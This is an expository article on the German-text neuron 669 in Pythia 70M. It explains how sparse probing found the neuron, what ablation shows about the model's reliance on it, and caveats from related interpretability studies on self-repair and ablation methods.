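# The German-text neuron in Pythia 70M and how its contextual n-gram circuits formed

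## Background: a small language model and a neuron for German

Pythia 70M is a small language model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. One of its neurons, number 669 in layer 3, is active on German text and inactive on English. When researchers fix its activation at the level it has on English text, the model predicts German worse, partly because later layers complete certain German word sequences well only while the neuron is active. The neuron already separates German from English early in training, at about the time the model learns to complete those sequences. The completions hardly depend on the neuron at that stage, but the model's reliance on it grows over the rest of training.

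Most of the evidence comes from two papers. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven Pythia models for single neurons that track a recognisable property of the text, and found some that track its language. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied how the rest of the smallest model uses the output of its German neuron, and when in training it began to do so.

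### How the model turns text into a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A token is often a whole word or part of one, and sometimes a comma. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Each token position has its own vector, called the residual stream, which is a list of 512 numbers in Pythia 70M. It starts as the token's embedding, a row the model looks up in a learned table. Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A component "reads from" the stream when it uses the stream as input, and "writes to" it when it adds its output.

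Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "security" can include information about the "social" before it. The MLP processes each position separately and does most of the pattern detection. Pythia runs the two parts in parallel on the same input, so the MLP in layer 0 receives information only about the current token. The MLP in layer 1 is the first to receive information about earlier tokens.

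A neuron, here, is one unit of an MLP just after the layer's nonlinear function. It has a list of 512 input weights, a single number called a bias, and a list of 512 output weights. Its activation is

activation = GELU(input weights · stream + bias)

where the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up", and the model rescales the stream before the product. GELU is a smooth function that gives roughly zero for strongly negative inputs and roughly the input itself for large positive ones. The model multiplies the activation by the output weights and adds the result to the stream. Training fixes both sets of weights, so on every token neuron 669 adds the same 512-number pattern, only stronger or weaker.

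Such a unit can also act as a logical AND. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of max(x + y − 1, 0), where x and y are each 1 when some property is present and 0 when it is not. The result is 1 if both properties are present and 0 otherwise. If x represents "the last two tokens were these" and y represents "the text is German", the unit detects a word sequence only in German. Below, "gating" means this dependence of a later computation on an earlier neuron, although the real network need not do it in a single unit.

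After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by another learned table, the unembedding, to get one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. It converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

Researchers judge the prediction by its loss, −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token 50%, the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats; if it gave 5%, the loss is 3.00. Each tenfold cut in probability adds about 2.3 nats, and a model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 on every token. The loss for a whole text is the average over its tokens, and increases in it are often reported as percentages. On a text with an average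 loss of 3 nats, a 10% increase is 0.3 nats per token, which cuts the typical probability on the right token by about a quarter.

### Pythia 70M and the Pile

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a suite of language models built for research on how models change with size and training. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with two versions of each size. Within a version, every model was trained on the same data in the same order. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, for each model, which researchers can use to study when the German neuron formed.

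Pythia 70M is the smallest model in the Pythia suite. It has six layers, numbered 0 to 5, each with 2,048 neurons, for a total of 12,288. About 19 million of its parameters are in those layers, and the rest are in the two tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits.

The neuron is in layer 3, so its input can contain only the token's embedding and what layers 0, 1 and 2 have added to it. Its output can affect the logits directly or through layers 4 and 5. Only two attention layers and two MLP layers can use the neuron's output, which makes it harder for the neuron to have much influence but easier for researchers to study it.

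The training text was the Pile, an 825 GiB corpus drawn from 22 sources, including web pages, medical papers, books, code and court opinions. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) present it as an English corpus. Biderman and colleagues considered a multilingual corpus but decided against it, partly because they did not feel qualified to vet one, and they call their models monolingual. The Pile still contains German, most obviously from EuroParl, the proceedings of the European Parliament from 1996 to 2012 in 21 languages. EuroParl makes up 0.73% of the Pile by weight. More German probably came from the web pages and YouTube subtitles, which also include languages other than English.

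EuroParl makes up under one percent of the Pile, but that is still a lot of text. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, counted 2.8 million EuroParl tokens among the 343 million in the Pile's validation set. At that rate, Pythia's training run of about 300 billion tokens included about 2.5 billion from EuroParl, of which about 120 million would be German if the text were split evenly among its languages. The German total is probably higher, because the languages of countries that joined the European Union from 2004 on have fewer years of proceedings.

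The experiments on the German neuron also use these proceedings, so the results mostly concern the German of parliamentary debate. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the EuroParl texts are similar in style and subject, so a search for a language neuron might find a neuron for style or topic instead. The English comparison text comes from the same parliament, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because a neuron that responded only to German speeches about fisheries policy could still look like a neuron for German.

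### German in pieces

Pythia uses a tokenizer that Black and colleagues built by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. They ran it on the Pile, so strings that are common there have their own tokens. For example, "Immunohistochemistry", which is common in the medical papers, is one token, while "Schwarzenegger" is split into five.

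German words tend to be split into more tokens than English ones because they are rare in the Pile and because German writes compounds without spaces. According to *Between words and characters* (2021), these compounds prompted a line of research on splitting them. The gap persists in recent tokenizers. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) reports that the one for OpenAI's gpt-oss uses 1.7 tokens per German word and 1.3 per English word. Pythia's tokenizer is older and was trained on a mostly English corpus, so it probably splits German words into more tokens than that. The even older GPT-2 tokenizer needs 25% more tokens than Pythia's for the same EuroParl text.

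Gurnee and colleagues describe neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia 70M and looked for its strongest activations over ten billion tokens of the Pile. Sixteen of the top twenty are on the token "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". The next token is "it", as in *Schönheit* ("beauty"), or a longer ending that starts with the same letters. The last few tokens are enough to predict this, so grammar and the meaning of the sentence add little.

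An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens, and a trigram is a sequence of three. Much of a model's task inside a German word is n-gram prediction, that is, recognising the last token or two and raising the logit of the usual continuation. But the tokens that make up German words can also appear in English. For example, "He" is an English pronoun, and "Die" is an English verb as well as a German article. Information about the passage's language would help a model choose between continuations and help keep a detector for a German sequence from responding to an English one.

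### Neurons with one job and neurons with many

Neuron 111 responds to "Schönheit", but also to "factors" in "prime factors" and to a token in "International Covenant". A neuron like this, active for several unrelated features, is called polysemantic, while a monosemantic neuron is active for exactly one feature. Gurnee and colleagues use "feature" to mean a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as being in French or being part of a web address.

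Polysemantic neurons are to be expected under superposition, when a network represents more features than it has neurons. Pythia's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion pairs of tokens, and although most never occur, the useful ones must far outnumber the model's 12,288 neurons, so n-grams alone make superposition inevitable. When features share neurons, one feature can partly trigger the detector for another, an error called interference.

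The harm from interference depends on whether the features ever occur together. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this by placing n features at equal distances around a circle, so that each is a direction in a plane. To test for a feature, they take the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction, add a negative bias and set any negative result to zero. With five features, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and the squared radius can be set to 1.447 and the bias to −0.447. When only one feature is present, its own test gives 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. The tests for its two neighbours give 1.447 × cos 72° − 0.447 = 0, and the other two give negative results, which become zero. Two dimensions can therefore hold five features without error if they never occur together, and the same method works for any larger number.

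Now suppose two features are present, with one absent feature between them on the circle. Each present feature pushes the other's test result below zero, so neither is detected. The only positive result, 0.447, is for the absent feature.

N-grams avoid this problem because only one n-gram of a given length can end at a given position. Text that ends in "social security" cannot also end in "prime factors". N-grams are also yes-or-no properties that are easy to detect from a couple of tokens. A few polysemantic neurons can therefore represent many n-grams together, with their summed activation identifying an n-gram that no single neuron could identify alone. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that do this for "social security". Each also fires on many other things, but their summed activation separates the phrase almost perfectly from everything else they tested. The circle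 construction concerns storage in the residual stream, and they expect that neurons rely on something similar but have not proved it.

Unlike an n-gram, the language of a passage holds for hundreds of tokens in a row. It therefore occurs together with every n-gram in the passage, and the circle works worst for features that occur together. The model has to infer the language from many small cues, so it may represent it more as a degree of confidence than as simply on or off. The language also affects the prediction of nearly every token. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that a model might dedicate a whole neuron to such a feature to avoid interference. They found neurons for languages and for programming languages that looked monosemantic, and called them context neurons.

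The researchers say only that the neurons looked monosemantic. Proving that their French neuron is monosemantic would require deciding what counts as French and then checking billions of tokens for rare exceptions, and the neuron also responds to French names in text that is not French. They also allow that even an important feature might share its neuron with a rare one that seldom occurs alongside it. The argument from interference makes a dedicated German neuron plausible but does not show that neuron 669 is one.

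### From the first paper to the second

Gurnee and colleagues studied more than a hundred features, so they examined each neuron only briefly. They showed that the model predicts worse without its context neurons, and suggested that these neurons could help it distinguish uses of a token that occurs in several contexts, such as the keyword "return" in different programming languages. They did not trace the signal into later layers, and they left some work to others, including tracking such neurons through Pythia's checkpoints.

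Quirke and colleagues did both for the German neuron. They named the German sequences that depend on it contextual n-grams, and they called the arrangement a second-order circuit, meaning one that training assembles from circuits that already existed and worked separately. The NeurIPS abstract of *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* uses "hierarchical feature" for the same idea. Wes Gurnee and Neel Nanda co-wrote both papers, and the second uses methods from the first, so it extends the first and is not an independent check on it.

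Neuron numbers may not match between the two papers. Gurnee and colleagues used the first release of the Pythia models, which EleutherAI replaced with retrained versions in March 2023. The training recipe for the 70M model hardly changed, but a neuron with the same number need not do the same thing in another training run. Quirke and colleagues repeated the search for German neurons and found that neuron 669 in layer 3 best separated German from English.

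## Activation evidence: how the German neuron was found

A neuron that tracks German should activate differently on German text than on other text, so the search starts by measuring how well each neuron's activation alone separates the two. Gurnee's and Quirke's teams both did this with sparse probing. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, without changing the model, to predict a known label such as the language of the text. A k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons as inputs, so with k = 1 it tests a single neuron.

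### A classifier with one input

The one-neuron probe is a logistic regression with two learned numbers, a weight w and an offset b:

probability that the text is German = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · activation + b)))

Training chooses w and b to minimise the probe's average loss on the correct labels. The predicted probability of German is 50% when the activation equals −b/w, so the fitted probe acts as a cutoff at that value. If w were 4 and b were −2, the cutoff would be 0.5. An activation of 0 would give a 12% probability of German, and an activation of 1 would give 88%.

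This probe has only two numbers to fit, so it can learn almost nothing about German on its own, and a good score has to come from the neuron. By contrast, Gurnee and colleagues describe a "probe" made of GPT-3 trained on a model's token embeddings. It could detect almost any property of the text, whether or not the smaller model had computed it.

One reason to test neurons one at a time instead of arbitrary mixtures of them is that the nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately. This gives training some incentive to align useful features with single neurons, but no such incentive to align them with single entries of the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on two-word phrases such as "social security" in the early layers of Pythia 1B, a larger model in the suite. The best 50 single neurons in a layer identified the phrases better than the best 50 random mixtures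 did.

### The search across nine languages

To test for languages, Gurnee and colleagues took 28,084 passages of up to 512 tokens from the EuroParl part of the Pile, in Swedish, Portuguese, German, English, French, Spanish, Greek, Italian and Dutch. They took each passage from a random position in a longer document, because the opening might reveal which country's representative was speaking. They ran a separate yes-or-no test for each language against the other eight, so about one passage in nine was a positive example.

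A German neuron might be active on only some German tokens, and the researchers could not know in advance which ones. So they averaged each neuron's activation over the whole passage and used that average as the probe's input. Within each layer, they ranked the neurons by the gap between their mean activation on the target language and their mean on the rest, and kept the top 1,024, which is half a layer in Pythia 70M. They then trained probes on these neurons, giving extra weight to the rarer positive examples, and tested them on passages not used in training.

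A neuron that is active only on French nouns also has a high average activation on French passages, so averages alone don't distinguish it from a neuron that is active on French text in general. To rule out such neurons, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the high-scoring neurons' activations on every token. They kept the neurons that were active on roughly all tokens of the target kind and on little else.

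The same search over nine programming languages and nine of the Pile's data sources also found a neuron for Go code and another for US patent office text. Most context neurons, including neuron 669, were in the middle layers. This fits the task, since the model needs a few layers to gather evidence from earlier tokens. The neurons' categories don't always match the ones a person would choose. For example, many of the programming-language neurons stop activating inside comments, which are part of the program file but consist mostly of ordinary prose.

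Probing finds only categories that the researcher thought to label. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a method that avoids this limitation in GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model. The method uses the model's weights and a single calibration text to approximate how several attention heads summarise the surrounding text, then looks for first-layer neurons that depend on that summary. One of them distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, a distinction few researchers would have thought to probe for.

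### The same token in two languages

After finding a context neuron, Gurnee and colleagues looked for the tokens on which its activation differed most between contexts. For example, neuron 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia 1B is active on the keyword "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. The token is identical each time, so the difference must come from the preceding text.

This comparison distinguishes a context neuron from a detector of typical German words. Such a detector could identify German text well by activating on "und" and "nicht", which are rare in English, but it would add no information beyond the token itself. The string "die" is a better test because the model uses the same embedding for the English verb and the German article. Only a neuron that uses earlier tokens can be active on "die" in a German speech and inactive on it in an English one.

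After the English "die", the next token is often "in", "of" or a full stop, while after the German "die" it is usually the start of a noun or adjective. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model could represent the German "die" as the sum of two vectors already in the residual stream, the token's embedding and the output of a language neuron.

However, the sum alone does not give the right prediction. The German neuron adds the same pattern to the stream on every token, so its direct contribution to the logits favours the same next tokens after "die" as after "Kommission". To favour nouns specifically after "die", a later layer has to combine the two signals, as the AND unit described earlier does.

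### The score of neuron 669

Quirke and colleagues ran a narrower test on every neuron in Pythia 70M. For each neuron, they collected 10,000 activations on German text and 10,000 on English text from the European Parliament. They fitted the one-neuron probe to 16,000 of these values, chosen at random, and tested it on the other 4,000. They mention no averaging over passages, so each value is probably the activation on a single token. That would make the task harder than Gurnee's, because a single token, such as a comma or a surname, may not indicate the language.

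They summarised the result with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of items labelled German that really are German. Recall is the share of the German items that the probe labelled German. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A probe with perfect precision that found only a tenth of the German text would have an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average of 1 and 0.1 is 0.55.

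Quirke and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.97 for neuron 669, which reached that score by checkpoint 30 of 154. If the 4,000 test items were half German and half English, the probe could get this score by labeling 1,940 of the 2,000 German items correctly and mislabeling 60 English items as German. Its recall would be 0.97, and so would its precision, since 1,940 of the 2,000 items it labeled German would be German.

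A probe that missed 118 German items and raised no false alarms would also have an F1 of 0.97, as would one that found all the German and raised 124 false alarms. The paper gives only the F1, so we can't tell whether the neuron tends to miss German or to be active on English. Some errors of both kinds are unavoidable, because the model has little evidence of the language in the first few tokens of a passage, and numbers and names look much the same in German and English.

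Chance is a poor explanation for the score. Picking the best of 12,288 neurons on the same test items does favour lucky ones, but with 4,000 items the sampling error on a score near 0.97 is only about 0.003. The baseline matters more. A probe that labelled everything German would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67, so the useful range runs from 0.67 to 1. The baseline depends on the share of German in the test, which differs between the two studies:

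| | Gurnee and colleagues | Quirke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe labels | a passage, by its average activation | a single activation |
| Comparison text | eight other European languages | English |
| Share of German | about 1 in 9 | 1 in 2 |
| F1 if everything is labelled German | 0.20 | 0.67 |

An F1 of 0.97 on balanced data does not mean that the neuron is almost always on German when it is active. A detector that caught 97% of the German and wrongly flagged 3% of everything else would have an F1 of 0.97 in the balanced test, but 0.88 if one item in nine were German. German is far rarer than that in the Pile. If one token in a thousand were German, the detector would correctly flag 970 tokens in a million and wrongly flag about 30,000, so only 3% of the flagged tokens would be German. A higher cutoff would improve that figure, and the false-alarm rate in other kinds of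 text may not be 3%.

Gurnee and colleagues encountered this with a neuron for the titles of scientific papers. It scored above 0.95 in their test, but when they counted its activations directly, fewer than half were on titles. Most of the rest were on section headings.

### Two releases of the model

The appendix to Gurnee's paper shows a set of language neurons from Pythia 70M. The German one may be neuron 669, but this is not certain. The abstract of Quirke's paper suggests the match because it credits prior work with finding a neuron that activates on German text, then places "this neuron" in a larger circuit.

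Gurnee's neurons come from the first release of the models, known as V0. The download page for that release, EleutherAI's *pythia-70m-v0* (2022), dates the model's files to 1 November 2022. According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*, the model card for the current release, the retrained models perform no differently on benchmarks. But two models can make equally good predictions with quite different neurons, so equal benchmark scores are little evidence that the retrained models have the same ones.

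Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their input and output weights, doesn't change what the model computes. Two training runs that start from different random weights may therefore not put a German detector in the same place, or form one at all. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared activations over 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point, and found counterparts for only 1–5% of neurons. Those that did recur usually had a clear interpretation, so a language neuron is more likely than most to recur.

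Quirke and colleagues say they used the same model as Gurnee's team but don't name the release. They did the work in the summer of 2023, when the retrained version was current. If they used it, the two papers probably describe two German neurons of the same kind in closely related models. Running both releases on the same text and correlating their neurons' activations would settle this.

Until someone does that, the earlier paper provides only limited evidence. Gurnee's comparison with eight other languages is the stronger test, but it was done on a V0 neuron, so its result may not carry over to neuron 669.

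### What a high score leaves open

The published test of neuron 669 compares German with English. A neuron active on everything except English would pass it perfectly, and so would one active on both German and Dutch. In a nine-language test like Gurnee's, the first would score only 0.22 as a detector of German, and the second 0.67. The second possibility is realistic, because Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, in *Language Arithmetics*, studied four much larger models across 21 languages and found that related languages share some language neurons. Testing neuron 669 on Dutch and Swedish would be easy and would show whether "German" is too narrow a name.

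The parliamentary text also does not rule out that the neuron detects something narrower than German, such as formal German. Gurnee's code neurons are inactive in comments, so a neuron can respond to only part of the category it is named for. Testing this neuron on German from novels, chat messages or recipes would show whether it has a similar limit.

Rare triggers are harder to rule out. Suppose neuron 669 were also active on an unrelated pattern that occurs once in 100,000 tokens of ordinary English. A random sample of 10,000 English tokens would miss it nine times out of ten, and if the sample did include it, it would be hard to tell apart from dozens of other false alarms. The pattern would still have occurred about three million times in Pythia's training run. A pattern found only in computer code or medical abstracts would never appear in parliamentary text.

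A high score can mislead when the comparison is too narrow. Many polysemantic neurons for two-word phrases separated a phrase almost perfectly from other word pairs containing one of its words, but that comparison left out the other text that activates these neurons.

A neuron's strongest activations are not enough to establish what it responds to. Neuron 111 in layer 1 would look like a neuron for German words about beauty to someone who read only its top twenty examples, because they include a run of words beginning "Schönhe". Gurnee and colleagues recommend also searching for strong activations in text where the target should be absent, which for neuron 669 would mean English, code and the other non-German languages in the Pile. Even then, someone has to decide whether "Kindergarten" in an English sentence counts as an exception. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish a neuron that responds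 to several related things, such as knives, forks and spoons, from a polysemantic one, but concede that nobody has a precise test for "related".

A probe also gives no evidence that the model uses what the neuron detects. Information about the text spreads widely through a network, and even randomly chosen single neurons averaged an F1 of 0.57 across Gurnee's features and models, compared with 0.83 for the best neurons. Gurnee's team also found neurons that tracked whether a person was an athlete or a politician, or was still alive. Switching off individual neurons like these barely changed the model's ability to classify people by these facts. The team suggests that the model had either computed the fact earlier, so that the neurons only reflected it, or held enough copies of it to do without one.

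Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons in Pythia 70M that detected German text with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training. For most of these neurons, switching off any one of them made no noticeable difference to the model's loss on German text. Switching off neuron 669 had the largest effect.

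## Ablation evidence: what the model loses without the neuron

To test whether the model uses neuron 669, researchers ablate it. They run the model on a text, replace the neuron's activation with a fixed value at every token, let the later layers compute as usual, and compare the loss with the intact model's. They usually report the difference as a share of the original loss:

relative loss increase = (loss with the neuron ablated − original loss) / original loss

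If the average loss on a German text rises from 2.0 to 2.2 nats, an increase of 10%, the typical probability of the correct token falls from 13.5% to 11.1%, which is about 0.82 (e^−0.2) of its previous value. The average doesn't show how the increase is spread across tokens. It would also rise by 0.2 nats if the loss rose by 2 nats on one token in ten, cutting that token's probability to about a seventh, and stayed the same on the other nine.

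### Choosing the replacement value

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to 0, while mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some reference text. Gurnee's team used zero ablation. Quirke's team used mean ablation, fixing each German neuron's activation at its average on English text.

A mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average over a reference text. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), this deletes the information that varies across the reference text and keeps whatever is constant. Suppose a neuron's activation were about 3 on German and about 0 on English. On German text, setting it to the German average of 3 would remove only its small fluctuations, and later layers would still receive the signal that the text is German. Setting it to the English average of 0 would remove that signal, so the English average is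 the useful one here.

Zero is an arbitrary replacement value for many components, because their usual output is far from zero. It is less arbitrary for an MLP neuron in Pythia, because GELU turns every negative input into a value between about −0.17 and 0, so a neuron that is off already outputs close to zero. If neuron 669 is normally off in English text, its English average should also be close to 0, and replacing its output with either zero or that average should do similar damage to the model's German predictions. Quirke and colleagues did not publish that average, so this is only an expectation.

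Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared replacement values for the corresponding units in attention layers, most of which have activations centred on zero. They ablated a random half of these units in the language model Mistral 7B. Constants close to a unit's usual value did similar damage. Setting each unit to its most common value raised the loss from 1.89 to 2.35, its mean to 2.43, and zero to 2.49. Activations taken from random or unrelated text, which varied with that text, did far more damage, raising the loss to between 4.5 and 5.9.

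### The size of the loss

In Pythia 70M, Gurnee and colleagues found that zeroing one French neuron raised the loss on French sequences by 8% on average. They also ablated a neuron for Go code and one for US patent documents. In each case the loss rose in the neuron's own context and hardly changed in other contexts.

Quirke and colleagues found that ablating neuron 669 in the fully trained model increased loss on German text by over 10%, measured on a validation set of 2,000 German examples from the European Parliament. The effect was much smaller early in training.

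The two figures are close, but the second does not replicate the first, because they concern different neurons, languages and replacement values, and probably different releases of the model. Relative increases also depend on the starting loss, so the same percentage is a larger increase in nats on text that the model predicts badly.

A 10% increase is large for one neuron out of 12,288. It also stands out among the 229 German detectors, most of which had no noticeable effect when ablated. That comparison is of limited value, though, because most of the 229 were good detectors only briefly. Many no longer track German in the trained model, so there is little reason to expect ablating them to harm its performance on German. A few others lasted and gradually became important too, so neuron 669 may not be the only German neuron the trained model uses.

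The damage is also uneven across German text. Quirke's team collected German trigrams that the model completed well with the neuron and badly without it. On these, the ablation more than doubled the loss. The team chose the trigrams for their dependence on the neuron, so the figure does not describe German in general, but it shows that the 10% average includes some predictions with much larger increases in loss.

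### Whether only German suffers

A rise in German loss does not make neuron 669 a German component. A neuron that every text depended on would also raise the loss on German. Showing that the damage is selective takes a measurement on other text, and for neuron 669 the published record is thin:

| Measurement for neuron 669 | Published result |
|---|---|
| Rise in German loss, pinned to its English mean | over 10% |
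| Rise in English loss under the same ablation | no figure |
| English loss of the intact model | a curve over training, without ablation |
| Neuron's direct boost to frequent English tokens | close to zero |
| Rise in loss on other languages or on code | no figure |
| Any loss under zero ablation | no figure |

Quirke and colleagues report that most of the 229 neurons had no noticeable effect on English loss, but this may not hold for neuron 669, which was the exception in the group for German. The neuron's direct boost to English tokens doesn't show its effect on English loss either, because the researchers computed the boost from the weights alone. It shows only which words the neuron boosts when active.

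Even if the English figure existed, it would be weak evidence. Pinning the neuron to its English mean changes its activation only on English tokens where it departs from that mean, so the English loss would barely rise for any neuron that is steady on English. The loss might even fall slightly if the neuron sometimes wrongly activates on English and boosts German words, because pinning it would remove those errors.

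Gurnee's zero ablations are a better test of selectivity because the researchers chose the ablation value without reference to any of the contexts, then measured the loss in all of them. For neuron 669, the most informative contexts to add would be Dutch and Swedish, since ablating it would raise the loss there too if the model also used it for related languages.

Zero ablation cannot change the model's predictions on text where the neuron's activation is already zero, so finding no effect on English mostly confirms that the neuron is off there. Researchers could also fix the neuron at its average German activation while the model reads English. If the model uses the neuron as a signal of German, its predictions for English should get worse, and later layers might start to complete German sequences in English text.

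Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show what a full test of selectivity involves and why it is needed. They searched five language models for the parts responsible for each of six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice science questions. They then ablated the parts found for each task and measured the loss of accuracy on that task and the other five. When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP layers, one search method found almost no selectivity: ablating a task's own parts lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's parts did. With a different search method, the gap was 5.4 points. Sets of individual neurons were much more selective.

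Li and Subramani also ablated random sets of the same size and type, because removing any part of a network reduces its capacity somewhat. An equivalent control for neuron 669 would be a sample of other layer 3 neurons with similarly large activations on German. Quirke's 229 neurons are a partial substitute, since the researchers chose them for their accuracy, not the size of their output.

### False signals

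Ablating a neuron replaces its activation with another value, which later layers use as they would any other. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm this can cause. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts wrong information, which may make the model process the text as if it were a different text or may conflict with the rest of the residual stream.

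Pinning neuron 669 to its typical English value probably does more than remove the German signal. After several hundred German tokens, the rest of the residual stream still contains plenty of evidence of German, so the model receives a combination that is rare in normal use. Some of the 10% effect may therefore come from the false English signal rather than the missing German one.

To estimate how much damage spoofing does, Li and Janson searched for the constant that harms the model least when it replaces a component's output. They tested attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 Small on a task where the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant did 11% of the damage of zero ablation and 33% of the damage of mean ablation, so most of the harm from those two methods came from the choice of value. A single neuron with a natural "off"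 state near zero should be less prone to spoofing, but nobody has measured it for neuron 669.

The best constant for a context neuron also depends heavily on the text. On German text alone, it would probably be close to the neuron's usual German activation, and the loss would barely rise. The neuron would then look unimportant, but only because the constant already supplied the information that the text is German. On text like the Pile, where German is rare, the best constant should be near the neuron's mean activation on English, since that suits almost every token. The English mean is therefore a sensible value for measuring what the model would lose without the neuron.

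Spoofing could inflate the 10% figure, but if the rest of the model did not use the neuron's output, changing that output to any value would have no effect. The loss of over 10% therefore shows that the model's predictions depend on this neuron, although the exact size of the dependence is uncertain.

### Compensation by later layers

Other errors make a component look less important than it is. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a player plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts, then measured the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token.

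Ablating a layer lowered the top token's logit by less than the layer's own contribution, because a later attention layer contributed more and some late MLP layers, which normally push that logit down, did so less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues called the attention response the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The general term for such compensation is self-repair. They warn against treating a component as unimportant because ablating it has little effect.

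That warning applies to the German detectors whose ablation had no noticeable effect. If two neurons carry the same signal and either is enough, ablating one at a time does no damage, but ablating both would. Quirke and colleagues describe a procedure for ablating one or more German neurons, but the losses they report for the 229 neurons come from individual ablations.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in the Pythia models on a million tokens of the Pile and found self-repair in these models too. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. The compensation was partial on average and varied erratically from token to token, and on some tokens the model predicted better without the head.

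Part of this recovery comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes the logits. Removing a component usually shrinks the stream, so the divisor gets smaller and the remaining components have a larger effect. If they also favour the correct token, its logit recovers somewhat. For one head in Pythia 160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the divisor shrank on 91% of tokens when the head's output was replaced with its output on other text, on 99% with mean ablation and on all of them with zero ablation. Across many layers and models, this rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough guide.

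More recent work disputes that later layers respond to damage at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, took four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge whether a statement is true. Instead of switching off the neurons that carry the verdict, they varied the strength λ of their signal. At λ = 1 the neurons are intact, at 0 their activations no longer distinguish true statements from false ones, and at −1 they have the values of the opposite verdict. Between these limits, the contribution of a later component to the verdict was close to a straight line:

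contribution = own part + γ · λ

A component with an own part of 1 and a γ of −3 contributes −2 in the intact model, so it opposes the verdict. When the signal is ablated (λ = 0), the component contributes 1, and someone who saw only the ablation would take this for a rescue. On this account, the component always opposed the signal in proportion to the signal's strength, and ablation removed what it was opposing. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change that Ahmad's team examined, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%, though the two studies used different models, tasks and measures.

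*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) fits this account. It reports that later layers correct earlier ones in ordinary processing, several times on nearly every token. If the same holds in Pythia 70M, the 10% is what remains after layers 4 and 5 offset some of the neuron's effect, and the intact neuron contributes more than the ablation suggests. Two layers leave less room for this than the dozens in a larger model, though Rushing and Nanda found some repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia 1B. None of these studies tested the German neuron.

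### Why one neuron matters less in a larger model

Gurnee and colleagues found that ablating one context neuron in Pythia 6.9B raised the loss by only 0.2%, compared with 8% for the French neuron in Pythia 70M. On a text with a loss of 2 nats, a 0.2% increase is 0.004 nats, which multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by 0.996.

The larger model has 524,288 neurons, about 43 times as many as the smaller one, so it can divide a function among more of them. Gurnee's team suggest that a feature covered by one neuron in a small model can split into several more specific ones. For example, instead of one neuron for text in capitals, a large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A language could split in the same way, with different neurons for legal French and conversational French, and ablating one of them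 would leave the others working. The larger model also has room for more duplicate neurons, and with 32 layers instead of six, it has more later layers to compensate for the ablation.

The comparison is limited because Gurnee and colleagues don't say which neuron the 0.2% refers to. The neurons they show from the 6.9B model track sources of text, such as patent filings, and the language neurons they show come from the 70M model. The two figures may therefore differ in the kind of neuron as well as the size of the model. The text gives no figures for the sizes in between, so readers can't infer a trend from it.

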